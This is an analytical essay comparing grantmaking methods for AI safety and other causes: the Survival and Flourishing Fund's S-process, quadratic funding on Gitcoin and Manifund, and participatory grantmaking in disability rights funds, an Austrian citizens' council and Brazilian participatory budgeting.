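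In 2025, seven grantees had already received more from speculators than the round later recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000 from speculators, and the round recommended $85,000. The excess for all seven totaled $590,000, compared with more than $6 million in Speculation Grants that the round confirmed. The published list covers only projects that recommenders supported, so these figures omit any Speculation Grant to a project that every recommender rejected and may overstate the speculators' accuracy.

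Speculators also act as gatekeepers. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. A recommender can add an application without one, but SFF says this is rare. An unusual project therefore usually needs a speculator to get it into the round and a recommender to fund it. This screening reduces the recommenders' workload and probably removes many weak proposals, but a project that no speculator understands may never reach the recommender who would have supported it.

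### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF began making some recommendations as matching pledges, which it pays only as other donors give. It wanted to draw in more donors and make grantees less dependent on SFF. Pledges to 29 organisations came to $8.83 million, about a quarter of the round.

Each applicant chooses a matching rate. At a rate of 1, Tallinn pays a dollar for every dollar from others, and at 0.25 he pays 25 cents. FAR.AI chose 0.25, so it had to raise almost $2.9 million elsewhere to collect its full $719,000. The algorithm raised the ratings of applicants who accepted pledges, to reflect the effect of the outside money.

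The size of a fair increase depends on whether the pledge brings in the outside money. If m is the matching rate and a is the share of outside gifts that donors would not otherwise have made, each dollar from Tallinn adds 1 + a/m dollars to the project. At a rate of 0.25, that is $5 if all the outside gifts are new, $2 if a quarter are, and $1 if none are. A commenter who had been through the matching process thought much of the outside money would have come anyway.

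If so, the increase favours organisations that already have donors. They can safely accept a low rate, which makes Tallinn's money appear to go further, while a new group that did the same might not raise enough to collect its pledge. FAR.AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI both chose a rate of 0.25, so part of their success with the synthetic recommender may come from the matching bonus rather than broad support. The bonus doesn't explain MIRI's uneven result, because the matching offer was the same in every track.

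### Too little time, and applicants who adapt

Recommenders have complained about the workload. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has served several times, including on the 2025 Freedom Track. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), he wrote that he worked well beyond the required hours but still lacked the time to investigate every promising application properly, so he had to rely on rules of thumb.

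A low rating can therefore mean that a recommender examined a project and disliked it, or that she hardly looked at it. Taking turns handles this better than averaging, because one recommender who studied a project closely can fund it alone. But someone first has to choose the project for closer study, and a recommender in a hurry is likely to start with names she knows. So time pressure could produce popularity bias even when every recommender is trying to avoid it.

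Applicants also respond to the people who judge them. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and helped develop the S-process software, writes in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. Under the turn-taking rule, an application that one recommender loves and eleven find dull can do better than one they all mildly like, so an applicant's best strategy may be to write for a single recommender.

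SFF makes this harder by changing the recommenders each round and keeping their names private by default. In 2025, nine of the twelve agreed to be named in the announcement of results. But anonymity has limited value when some recommenders serve repeatedly and publish their opinions about which charities deserve money. Publishing those opinions also helps donors decide whom to trust, so a funder can't easily get that benefit without the risk.

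Recommenders and recipients also overlap. Besides the case of the two MIRI leaders, Lightcone Infrastructure received a recommendation of $1.3 million in a round that used software it had helped build. The published figures contain no evidence that Lightcone influenced the result.

### Faster rounds and the 2026 changes

Lightcone Infrastructure ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023, with Tallinn as the main funder, in an attempt to make the process faster. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023) promised an application that took one or two hours. The organisers chose about five evaluators to judge the applications, partly for their reasoning ability and partly because their networks included applicants and referees. The programme recommended $9.62 million in grants, which SFF included in its total for that half-year.

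SFF's process grew in 2026. SFF had estimated $14–28 million for the main round, but according to Manifund's figures, Tallinn's share alone exceeded that, and Moskovitz's share brought the total to about $63 million.

SFF also planned three smaller rounds of $2–4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each would have its own specialist recommenders, to reach projects that earlier rounds might have overlooked. Choosing different recommenders is the natural way to reach such projects, since the S-process gives nothing to a project that no recommender supports. But SFF did not appoint specialist speculators, so a climate project still had to impress one of the existing speculators to be sure of a place.

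Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026 and had decided its first round of grants by November, changes more of the process. Evaluators and funders enter a ranked list of priorities instead of attending a fixed series of meetings. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. Of the initial $100,000, the first funder pays about $67,000 and the second about $33,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

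Habryka has dropped the speculators' gate, the special treatment of matching pledges and the requirement that evaluators look at every application. He expects a new evaluator to need at least 40 to 50 hours at first, then 20 to 30 each quarter. Letting evaluators stick to subjects they know and carry their work over to later rounds should ease the time pressure that Mowshowitz described. An application outside every evaluator's speciality may get no careful reading, though Lightcone's staff give every application a preliminary rating.

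Evaluators on the new platform normally receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so an evaluator who guides $5 million in grants earns $100,000. That could attract people who would not do the work for less. It also pays them for persuading donors, who give their approval long before anyone can tell whether the grants succeeded. A funder could delay part of the fee for two or three years and pay it only if independent reviewers still thought the grants were good.

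## Quadratic funding: matching many small donations

Quadratic funding can combine the choices of thousands of people whom the funder has never met, whereas the S-process combines the opinions of about a dozen people whom the funder trusts. A sponsor sets aside a matching pool, people donate to the projects they like, and a formula divides the pool so that a project with many small donations gets more matching money than one with a single large donation of the same total.

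Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed the formula in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). They meant it for public goods such as free software, which people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. Most of the evidence comes from Gitcoin, a website that raises money for open-source software and other projects, many of them connected to Ethereum.

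### The formula

A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. The project's raw subsidy is F minus the sum of these donations, and the sponsor pays it. If the pool can't cover every raw subsidy, the organiser shrinks them all by the same proportion.

Suppose the pool is $1,000 and three projects each raise $100.

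| Project | Donations | Formula total | Raw subsidy | Paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $971 |
| B | 4 of $25 | $400 | $300 | $29 |
| C | 1 of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

An ordinary match would have paid each project $333. Project A does so well because every pair of donors adds to the subsidy. A hundred donors form 4,950 pairs, four donors form six, and a single donor forms none.

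The same feature makes the rule easy to cheat. If C's only donor opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each, C's raw subsidy also becomes $9,900, and the pool pays A and C $493 each and B $15. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many people. If the donor also runs project C, he gets his $100 back along with the $493, so he profits as long as each fake account costs less than about $4.90.

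### Why the rule is optimal in theory

Public goods usually get too little money because each donor receives only a small part of the benefit. For example, each extra dollar of funding for a piece of software might be worth two cents to each of its 100 users. The dollar would do $2 of good in total, but no selfish user would spend a dollar to gain two cents.

Under quadratic funding, if all 100 users have given the same amount, one extra cent from any of them raises the project's funding by about a dollar. A user who values that extra dollar of funding at two cents will give the cent, and she stops giving when she values it at only one cent. At that point an extra dollar is worth $1 to the 100 users together, which is what it costs, so the project has the right amount of money.

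The result also holds when donors value the project differently. Each donor gives until the value she puts on an extra dollar of funding equals √cᵢ divided by the sum of all the square roots. These fractions add up to one, so the last dollar is worth a dollar to the group, and the sponsor doesn't need to know how much each donor values the project.

This works only if the pool covers the full subsidy, donors know what others will give, and donors care only about their own benefit. All three assumptions usually fail in philanthropy.

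### Pools that run out

The raw subsidy grows with the number of pairs of donors, so doubling the number of donors who each give the same amount roughly quadruples the matching money needed. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) examined these subsidies in two Gitcoin rounds in late 2020. In the main categories, the subsidies required by the formula exceeded the matching pool in less than four days. By the end of the earlier round, they were about 12 to 20 times the pool. In the later round, which had about four times as many donors, they reached 120 times the pool in one category.

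Adding money didn't help much. When Gitcoin unexpectedly enlarged three of its pools by 25% partway through a round, the shortage eased slightly and then kept growing. Donors didn't give more in response.

A shortage of matching funds weakens the incentive that makes the rule optimal. If the formula calls for 20 times the available pool, an extra cent from one of 100 equal donors adds about six cents to the project instead of a dollar. Pasquini's formula implies that these donors would stop giving when another dollar for the project was worth about $17 to them as a group. Four equal donors to a smaller project would stop when another dollar for it was worth about $3.50 to them as a group. The sponsor could therefore do more good by moving money from the small project to the large one.

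This result is the opposite of the usual complaint that quadratic funding gives popular projects too much, but it holds only if donors are selfish and well informed. Pasquini's *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) proposes a variant in which the organiser keeps the individual donations and can add them to the next round's pool. In theory, this makes the last dollar about equally valuable in every project, though the proof still assumes perfect information.

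A fixed pool also makes quadratic funding mainly a way for a rich sponsor to find out what people want. Under the full formula, the sponsor provides 90% of a project's money when ten people give equal amounts, and 99.9% when 1,000 people do. A sponsor who hopes to raise new money from the public would probably do better with an ordinary match.

### Donors who are uncertain or generous

How much a donor should give depends on what everyone else gives, which she usually doesn't know. Luis Mota Freitas and Wilfredo Maldonado studied donors who know only their own preferences and found that, except in some special cases, quadratic funding no longer produces the right amount of funding. In some versions of their model, it approaches that amount as the number of donors grows, but even then a much simpler rule generally does better.

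Freitas, in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* (2023), illustrates how hard the calculation is. If 1,000 people each give $1, the formula total is $1 million. If one of them gives $2 instead, the total rises by more than $800. Few donors would work this out, and the answer changes whenever someone else gives. Gitcoin helps by showing donors an estimate of the match their gift will get. Freitas expects most people to give what feels right and hope for a good match, in which case the proof no longer applies.

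Generosity causes a different error, because the formula counts people who donate to help someone else as if they would benefit themselves. Suppose a project would help only Ana, and she and 20 friends who want to help her each give $1. The formula total is $441. A project that would help each of two strangers as much as Ana gets a total of only $4 if each stranger gives $1, although it does twice as much good.

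Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding gives a project more than the best amount if even one donor cares about another person who benefits. When the pool is fixed, the excess comes out of other projects' matches, and a large enough group of friends can take nearly the whole pool.

This is a serious problem for charities, because most of their donors give to help someone else. Weyl helped invent the method, so his part in the paper makes the criticism more credible.

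### What the early rounds funded

Gitcoin's third round, in 2019, raised $163,279 from 477 donors for 80 projects and added a $100,000 matching pool. In *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Buterin liked most of the results. The donors supported education and community projects more than the Ethereum Foundation did, and he thought the foundation had been wrong to neglect them. Their donations also put a very simple digital wallet near the top of the results, which made him think technical people like himself undervalued ease of use.

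In both cases, a crowd found what experts had missed. The donors had first-hand knowledge because they had used the wallet or learned from the educational material.

Gitcoin's own maintenance fund fared less well, receiving $1,119 in donations and a $202 match. Buterin thought it clearly deserved more, and the Ethereum Foundation was already supporting Gitcoin through ordinary grants. People can easily overlook maintenance work, even when they depend on it.

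Buterin also noticed how much the match favoured well-known projects. Prysm and Nimbus were both developing software for the same Ethereum upgrade, but Prysm attracted $2.23 in matching money per dollar donated and Nimbus only 44 cents. Buterin doubted that Prysm was more of a public good and attributed at least part of such gaps to unequal attention. Marketing that reaches ten times as many donors can produce up to 100 times as much subsidy.

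He suggested softening the formula by replacing the square roots with c^(2/3) and the final square with a power of 1.5. In the $1,000 example above, this would give project A $900 and project B $100, instead of $971 and $29. The single donor would still attract no matching funds.

Gitcoin's organisers later reported the same problem. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin rounds and asked open questions about what they liked and disliked. Six brought up the method's tendency to reward popularity. One said that donors don't have time to read every description, so the result depends on "how many people are able to recall your project's name". Another said some teams were better at marketing than at building.

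One interviewee had no criticism of quadratic funding, and the manager who complained about name recognition also thought that projects which promoted themselves heavily but delivered nothing lost support after a round or two. This correction works for software because users soon notice whether a program does its job. Most donors would find it much harder to tell whether a theoretical alignment project had made progress.

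Many rounds also cap the share of the pool that one project can receive. This limits the damage from an advertising campaign, but it doesn't help donors tell good projects from bad ones.

### Fake accounts and traded favours

The first defence against Sybil attacks is to check that donors are real. *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Lessa Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) describes how Gitcoin scored accounts for signs of fraud and gave a larger match to donors who verified their identity on several other services. This makes fake accounts harder to set up, but it also makes donating more of a chore, and organisers of later rounds complained about that.

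Identity checks can't stop real people from conspiring. Some project leaders offered bribes for donations, and Gitcoin asked users to report them. It received about 35 reports in its eighth round, which had almost 5,000 donors. The reports were unproven accusations, and other schemes may have gone unreported, so the count is a poor measure of how common cheating was.

Project leaders can also help one another without an explicit bribe. Suppose two of them each have $100 to donate. If each gives only to his own project, neither gets a subsidy. If each gives $50 to both, the formula doubles each project's $100 to $200. In a single round, each has a reason to accept the other's $50 and give all his own money to his own project. But Gitcoin held rounds every few months, so anyone who cheated could expect to lose his partner's support in the next one.

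Pasquini found that when project teams gave to other projects, the recipient's team gave back about 20% of the time. He considers this a lower bound because Gitcoin's records may not list every team member. These reciprocal gifts aren't necessarily collusion, since people who work on related software often admire each other's work. This makes collusion hard to police, because the organiser can't tell from the donations alone whether two teams are friends, customers or conspirators.

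Gitcoin's third round limited the total subsidy that any one pair of donors could trigger across all projects. This reduced the influence of large donors. A project with two gifts of $4,500 received a match of $415 instead of about $2,000, while a project with no gift above $100 received $1,274 instead of about $750. But Jiajia and colleagues point out that such limits can also penalise honest communities whose members support the same things.

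Screening voters in advance doesn't remove the problem either. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, rewards projects after they have shown results, and selected voters called badgeholders decide how much each project receives. Its first round used quadratic voting, which adds up the square roots of the amounts that voters assign to a project. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* that even if no badgeholder can vote under two names, two badgeholders with different favourites can each increase their voting power by a factor of 1.41 (the square root of two) if both split their votes equally between the two projects. The gain is smaller than the doubling in the Gitcoin example because Optimism's rule doesn't square the sum.

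Optimism later tried other rules, which had their own weaknesses. The second round used the average of the amounts voters assigned to each project. If the average leaves out people who assigned nothing, opponents can lower it by assigning almost nothing. Five opponents could cut the average of a project with ten supporters by a third this way. Counting every voter prevents this, but then the result is the same as adding up the votes. The third and fourth rounds used versions of the median, the middle value, which one extreme vote can't move far. But a group of opponents can still lower it with tiny votes if the rule ignores zeros.

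### Rewarding agreement between different groups

Miller and colleagues developed a variant, connection-oriented quadratic funding, which gives a larger match to projects whose supporters have little else in common. It compares groups of donors instead of individuals, and a project's match grows when its supporters include both people who belong to only one of two groups and people who belong only to the other. Gitcoin has used this variant since late 2023.

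Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they supported in the round. Suppose Ana and Ben each give $10 to project A. The ordinary formula adds a raw subsidy of $20. Under the new rule, the subsidy depends on where else they gave:

| Other donations | Raw subsidy for project A |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| Ana and Ben each give $10 to project B | $0 |
| Ana gives $10 to B and Ben gives $10 to C | $10 |

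A crowd of fake accounts that supports only one project therefore earns nothing. An attacker could make the accounts look different by spreading small gifts around, but the rule gives small gifts little weight, which reduces the benefit. Gitcoin dropped an earlier version of the grouping that made this attack much easier. The first design had stronger mathematical protections, but its results were so even that organisers couldn't see how it favoured good projects.

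The second row of the table shows the drawback of the change. If two well-informed donors study the options separately and choose exactly the same projects, the rule treats their agreement as a sign of collusion. One of the round managers said this had happened. Agreement between independent judges is good evidence of quality, but it produces the same list of donations as coordination, so the rule can't separate the two.

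Gitcoin's organisers still preferred the variant. Of the 38 rounds between late 2023 and the study, 32 used it or a blend of the old and new rules, distributing about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight interviewees thought the variant distributed money better. But half worried that people would have less reason to take part, because donors could no longer expect a large match for a small gift and campaigning for donors brought in less money.

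Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors in five groups who decided how much to give to a single project. The variant came closer to the best amount of funding than either the ordinary formula or plain donations at every level of concern for others they tested. It did so even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom. But the simulation assumed an unlimited matching pool and had no competing projects, so it left out the conditions that caused most of Gitcoin's problems.

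The evidence for the variant is encouraging, but it is not independent, because one of the variant's designers worked part-time for Gitcoin during the research. The interviews also measured satisfaction rather than what the projects achieved.

### Gitcoin's turn to other methods

By 2025 Gitcoin was using quadratic funding as one method among several. Gitcoin's *Case Studies* describe a round for software that connects different parts of Ethereum. The round drew money toward analytics and other visible tools, and its organiser concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for deep infrastructure work". One would expect this, because users see a dashboard every day but may never learn which library it relies on.

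Another 2025 programme offered up to $155,000 to 19 projects, paid as they reached agreed milestones. People evaluated the proposals with help from AI. A third round replaced quadratic funding with conviction voting, in which a vote counts for more the longer the voter leaves it in place. A fourth combined donations with two AI models' evaluations of each project's impact.

Gitcoin kept using the original method. In late 2025, it and the donation platform Giveth distributed $300,000 in quadratic matching to 64 projects, and 1,286 donors took part. The organisers had chosen the projects beforehand, so donors divided the money among candidates that had already passed some scrutiny. This is a sensible division of labour because the organisers can check facts once for everyone.

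The sums are small for research. The Giveth rounds averaged about $4,700 per project, and a 2024 round split $39,000 among 49 science projects, or about $800 each. A project can raise more in later rounds, but researchers can't easily plan two years of work around a match that depends on how many people donate.

### EA Community Choice

The closest test of quadratic funding for AI safety was a $200,000 round that Manifund ran in August and September 2024 for projects that serve the effective altruism (EA) community. Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to find the ways to do the most good, and many AI safety workers and donors belong to it. An anonymous donor supplied all the money, half for participants to give away and half for the matching pool.

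Manifund's choice of quadratic funding in 2024 is a little surprising, given an earlier comment by its founder, Austin Chen, on Freitas's essay. Chen wrote that Manifold, a prediction-market company he also co-founded, had tried the method in 2022, and that in his opinion it hadn't done much to encourage donations or to pick good charities. He advised funders who wanted an unusual method to consider the S-process. Manifund joked that its staff were "suckers for elegant theory" and said it chose quadratic funding because it was "theoretically optimal".

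Its more serious reason was that a few large funders made most of the decisions about the community, and Manifund suspected that they missed local knowledge. Anyone could claim $100 to give away. People received another $100 for each of these:

- pledging to give 10% of their income
- organising a local EA group
- earning 100 points on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site
- volunteering at certain conferences
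- working full time in an EA job or on an EA grant
- having done any of these before 2022
- already having a Manifund account

The maximum was therefore $800. Someone who put $800 into one project had about 2.8 times as much influence on its formula total as someone who gave $100, because the formula uses square roots. The bonuses favoured people with experience, but also insiders, including those whose employers were asking for money.

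Manifund suggested that participants reward projects that had already helped them. Project leaders could give to their own projects if they disclosed it. Participants could also add their own money, but they could not pay to reduce a project's match. Manifund recognised that such negative votes might be better in theory but worried that they would cause drama.

About 340 people took part, and the round listed 79 projects. According to Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, 54 projects received a total of $99,230 in matching money.

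| Project | Match |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $24,628 |
| Act I, on how several AI models and people behave together | $14,830 |
| Connect For Animals, a website for people who oppose factory farming | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute, which trains young people to oppose factory farming | $10,071 |
| Thrive Philanthropy | $3,133 |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | $2,566 |
| MATS, the AI safety training programme | $1,501 |
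| An office for AI safety researchers in Serbia | $211 |

The first four projects received 64% of the match, and half of the 54 received less than $500 each. Apart from Lightcone and Act I, the ten or so projects that mainly concerned AI safety or governance shared about $4,100. At least 13 animal welfare projects shared roughly $36,000.

We can't tell from these amounts whether the participants chose well. MATS already had large funders, so a small match may have been sensible. MATS can also have an enormous effect on a few hundred people without having helped most of the voters. Lightcone had an advantage because a large share of the community uses its forum, LessWrong. Its win fits the instruction to reward past help, but it is hardly an example of scattered knowledge revealing a project that professional funders had missed. The Serbian office is closer to that kind of project, but its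 match was too small to make much difference.

One participant, who had $600 to give, described spending three evenings on the proposals with his partner. They read them separately, then compared notes, and his partner was surprised by how often they disagreed. They spread the money widely, partly to attract more matching and partly because they thought a sign of support was worth more to a project than an extra $10. He found the animal welfare proposals more convincing than the AI ones, which he thought had weaker plans and less of a track record. He suspected that better AI projects already had plenty of money and hadn't applied.

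That couple took more care than a sponsor could expect from most people giving away a few hundred dollars of someone else's money. They also noticed that most project leaders seemed to give nothing to their own projects, while a handful gave themselves everything. The formula adds little matching money when a project has a single donor, so this behaviour didn't distort the pool much, but it wasted some of the other $100,000 because those leaders passed on no information about anyone else's work.

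Giving participants the money to donate also removed quadratic funding's main safeguard. In theory, people reveal how much they value a project by giving up money they could have spent on themselves. Participants who received $100 to give away had to choose between charities, but they could pick the first familiar name without giving up any of their own money.

People also argued about the donor's anonymity. One organiser of an EA group refused to take part because, after the collapse of FTX, he wanted groups to know whose money they were taking. Others thought the likely grants were too small to justify an investigation, and one person replied that the donor was a committed, long-standing member of the community.

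Manifund could still learn more from the round at little expense. The donations were public, so someone could recalculate the payments under an ordinary match to see how much of the concentration came from the formula and how much from the donors' preferences. Specialists who didn't know the results could also rate the 79 projects to test whether broad support was related to quality.

### Can small donors judge alignment research?

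Open-source software suits quadratic funding because its users can donate and know what it is worth to them. But if alignment research works, most of the people who benefit will never hear of it, and many haven't been born. Suppose an extra dollar for a research project would be worth one cent to each of a million people, but only 100 of them donate. If those 100 are selfish, the formula will count only $1 of benefit from that dollar, when the total is $10,000.

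In practice, people donate to alignment research to protect others, which brings back the opposite error. The match then depends on how many generous people have heard of a project and believe in it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Technical work has a further disadvantage because few people can judge it. If ten specialists each give $100 to a promising theoretical project and 1,000 readers each give $1 to a newsletter about AI risk, both projects raise $1,000. The formula calls for a subsidy of $9,000 for the research and $999,000 for the newsletter, so the newsletter gets 111 times as much matching money. The difference comes from the size of the newsletter's audience, however good the newsletter is.

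A sponsor could let only alignment researchers donate, since they would know more and the organiser could easily check their identities. But researchers in a small field know one another, so friendship and traded favours would influence the result more. Freitas also argues that quadratic funding is the wrong tool for collecting expert opinions. Experts directing a foundation's money aren't buying something for themselves, and support from ten of them instead of one justifies more confidence in a project, but not 100 times as much money. He thinks some form of voting would suit grantmakers better.

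Quadratic funding also has no good way to stop a harmful project. People who oppose it can only decline to donate, which has the same effect as never having heard of it. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl suggested allowing negative contributions, but people in a small field might then spend their money on feuds. Gitcoin lists among its successes Tornado Cash, a privacy tool that the US Treasury later sanctioned. Whether or not the sanctions were justified, the formula counted only the people who wanted the tool. For AI safety, someone would have to screen out dangerous research and reckless campaigns before the round opened.

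The method makes more sense for things many people in the field use, such as research software, courses, forums and shared offices. A funder could set aside a few hundred thousand dollars a year for these, screen projects for harm, and let researchers and students give their own money. It should cap each project's share of the pool and try the gentler formula Buterin proposed, because the field's best-known institutions would otherwise get most of the money.

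## Participatory grantmaking: letting affected people decide

Participatory grantmaking gives influence over grants to the people they are meant to serve. Many of these people have no money to donate, so they would have no influence under quadratic funding, which gives it to donors. Foundations have used participatory grantmaking mainly for social causes such as community health and minority rights, where the people affected are fairly easy to identify.

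### Advice, shared decisions and full control

Participatory grantmaking covers arrangements that give participants very different amounts of power. At Foundation North in New Zealand, ten young leaders from Pacific communities recommended grants, but the chief executive made the final decision, so they were advisers. Other funders put participants and donors on one committee, where they decide together. A few funders hand over the money and accept whatever the participants choose.

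Foundations rarely let grantees make funding decisions. In a 2021 University of Washington survey of 148 large American foundations, about a quarter consulted grantees on these decisions, but only 11% let grantees make them, according to *Participatory Grantmaking*, a review of the evidence by Ang, Abdo and colleagues (2023).

The Disability Rights Fund, which supports groups run by disabled people in poorer countries, has moved most of the way from the first arrangement to the third. By mid-2021, it and a sister fund had made more than 1,400 grants worth over $40 million, an average of roughly $29,000 each. *Reflecting a Movement's Principles in Grantmaking Structure* (Levine and Kawano-Chiu, 2021) describes the fund's history. When it began in 2008, a panel of 12 activists, nine of them disabled, advised it on where to work and how large the grants should be. The panel knew so much more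 than the donors that the donors agreed to make decisions jointly, through a committee of four donors and four disabled activists. In 2018 the fund raised the number of activists to six, which gave them a majority, and let the committee approve grants itself instead of recommending them to the board.

The International Disability Alliance, a network of disability organisations, nominates the activists. The fund tells the alliance which regions and types of impairment the committee lacks. Activists serve limited terms and receive a fee, and the fund pays for their travel, interpreters and personal assistants.

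Program officers, most of them disabled people from the countries they cover, help applicants write proposals and then choose which ones to recommend. Committee members vote on each recommended grant in a confidential survey. They then meet to discuss strategy and any grant that at least one member did not approve. The fund introduced the survey because donors had too much influence in open discussion. Their influence came partly from having staff to help them digest the paperwork, which activists had to read alone.

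The committee used to examine every proposal closely but now leaves most of that work to the program officers. One interviewee called its role in individual grants a "rubber stamp" and thought the change was good. The fund now looks a lot like a central funder whose staff come from the community it serves. This arrangement may use local knowledge better than a committee can, since an officer knows the groups in her own country, while a committee member has to judge groups in many countries.

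### An heiress and fifty strangers

In 2024, the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn gave up all control over €25 million of her inheritance and let a citizens' council, the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung ("Good Council for Redistribution"), give it away. According to Research Live's *Citizens determine how to spend heiress's wealth following deliberative project*, a research agency recruited the council by sending invitations to 10,000 random addresses. The agency then used statistical methods to choose 50 of the people who replied, so that the group would resemble the Austrian population.

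According to *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer and Schindler, 2024), the members met for six weekends. They spent most of the first two listening to experts, then split into groups by topic to research possible recipients. The organisers put the money in a trust account before the council began and set only a few limits, such as a ban on grants to political parties, profit-making projects or unconstitutional groups.

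Each member received €1,200 per weekend, twelve times what Austria's citizens' climate council had paid. These payments came to at most €360,000, or 1.4% of the money the members gave away. Moderators, interpreters and childcare cost extra.

The council chose 77 organisations, which received about €325,000 on average. Newser's *50 People Just Gave Away This Heiress's $27M* reports that one of the four grants above €1 million went to the Momentum Institute, a left-wing think tank. Engelhorn campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, and her organisers had made wealth distribution the council's subject, so this grant may partly reflect how they framed the task. But more than two-thirds of Austrians already considered the distribution of wealth unfair, so a council with a different agenda might have chosen similarly.

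### The right to decide

One argument for participation is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect their lives. Disability activists express this in the slogan "Nothing about us without us". The other argument is that affected people know things that staff don't. In the University of Washington survey, 88% of foundations gave more effective grantmaking as a reason for involving outsiders, and 45% said they wanted to shift power to the people most affected.

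The difference matters when the two arguments conflict. If people have a right to decide, a fund should let them do so even if its staff would choose slightly better grants. If participation is only a way to gather knowledge, the fund should drop it whenever another method works better.

One objection to the first argument is that donors may give their own money to whomever they like, and a person who receives no grant usually hasn't lost anything that belonged to her. The first argument is stronger when a grant could harm people who never agreed to the risk, or when a foundation has taken over work that an elected government would normally do.

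Evidence about results can't settle whether people have this right, but it can show whether a process gives them a fair say. The Austrian council did fairly well. Of the 39 members who answered a survey at the end, 92% said they could contribute their ideas. About 15% said the discussions had changed their minds, and another 46% said they partly had. About a fifth thought some members had too much influence. One member said the mood worsened as decisions about money approached, and that people began offering to support one another's proposals.

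These figures probably make the council look a little better than it was. The council commissioned the research itself, and 11 of the 50 members did not answer the final survey. Those who dropped out after the first survey were mostly men and unusually interested in politics, and some may have been dissatisfied.

### Do affected people choose better grants?

In their review, Ang and colleagues found only six papers on participatory grantmaking in academic journals. They concluded that the evidence neither supports nor disproves the claim that participatory grantmaking works better than other methods. Two members of the team had helped run a participatory programme for the Paul Ramsay Foundation, which paid for the review, so they had little reason to understate the method's success.

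Porticus (2024), a funder that studied participation more broadly, thinks the evidence for it is robust. But some of its main examples concern what participants valued or learned. For example, a youth programme in Sierra Leone increased the capacity of the groups involved and gave young people a larger part in decisions. These benefits are real, but they aren't evidence that the panel picked better projects than staff would have.

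The research on the Disability Rights Fund has the same weakness. Levine and Kawano-Chiu had no comparison group and interviewed 26 people, all of them grantees, staff, or members of the board or committee. Kawano-Chiu also worked for the fund. Activists said their influence had led to more and better grants for neglected groups, such as people who are both deaf and blind. The fund could check whether the number of these grants rose by counting them before and after activists gained power.

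Two studies did compare who won grants, but not what the grants achieved. McGinnis Johnson's *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2013) examined six funders that each had a traditional board and a board of community volunteers. The community boards gave a larger share of their grants to new applicants and grassroots groups. But when both kinds of board chose among similar, professionally run charities, the community boards were more likely to favour older ones. Volunteers who can't easily check a charity's work apparently rely on its age as a sign of quality, as wealthy trustees do.

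Wojcik, Ford and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Grantmaking*, compared two ways of judging the same applications for a data project. Two researchers scored each application against written criteria, and 17 staff members put stickers on the applications they liked. Of the 14 organisations with budgets below $5 million, three passed under the criteria and six under the sticker vote, even though the organisers had hidden the names on written applications.

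This is a mild warning to critics who want AI safety funders to adopt scoring rubrics, because larger organisations may be better at writing applications that score well. But a difference of three organisations could easily be chance. The judges in both groups also worked for a research institute and weren't the people the projects were meant to help.

Responding to demands for proof, a practitioner quoted in Candid's *Whose Impact Are We Measuring?* says participatory funds can't afford formal evaluations and asks who gets to define "impact". The point about money is fair, and large foundations that want evidence should pay for it. The question of who defines impact is a good reason to let participants help choose the measure of success. Evaluators could then apply that measure to grants chosen by staff as well.

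### When participants fund themselves

The Paul Ramsay Foundation's programme shows how easily participation can turn into capture. The foundation selected ten Australian organisations working on social disadvantage and had them rate one another's projects. The five highest-rated received A$150,000 each. The foundation then gave the group another A$1 million and asked it to consider funding organisations outside the programme. The group chose instead to fund a network for six of its ten members. The network may have been useful, but no outsider had a say in whether it was the best use of the money.

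Voting among people who know one another also favours applicants with many friends. Ang and colleagues cite a transgender group in Mexico City that never won a grant despite applying for several years to a fund where applicants voted. A small minority can lose every vote even when everyone votes honestly, which is a serious problem for a method meant to help neglected groups. Reserving seats or money for minorities would help, but someone would have to decide which minorities qualify.

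### Evidence from Brazilian cities

Governments have tested a similar idea on a much larger scale through participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began in 1989, and many others followed, so researchers could compare cities that adopted the practice with cities that didn't.

*The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (Gonçalves 2014) compared cities that adopted participatory budgeting with other cities from 1990 to 2004. Adopting cities raised the share of spending that went to health and sanitation by 2 to 3 percentage points relative to the others. Their infant deaths fell by an additional 1 to 2 per 1,000 infants, about 5–10% of the 1990 rate. *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (Touchton and Wampler 2014) followed Brazil's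 253 largest cities for about 20 years and also found lower infant mortality where residents helped set the budget. The estimated rate was almost 20% lower in cities that had kept the practice for more than eight years.

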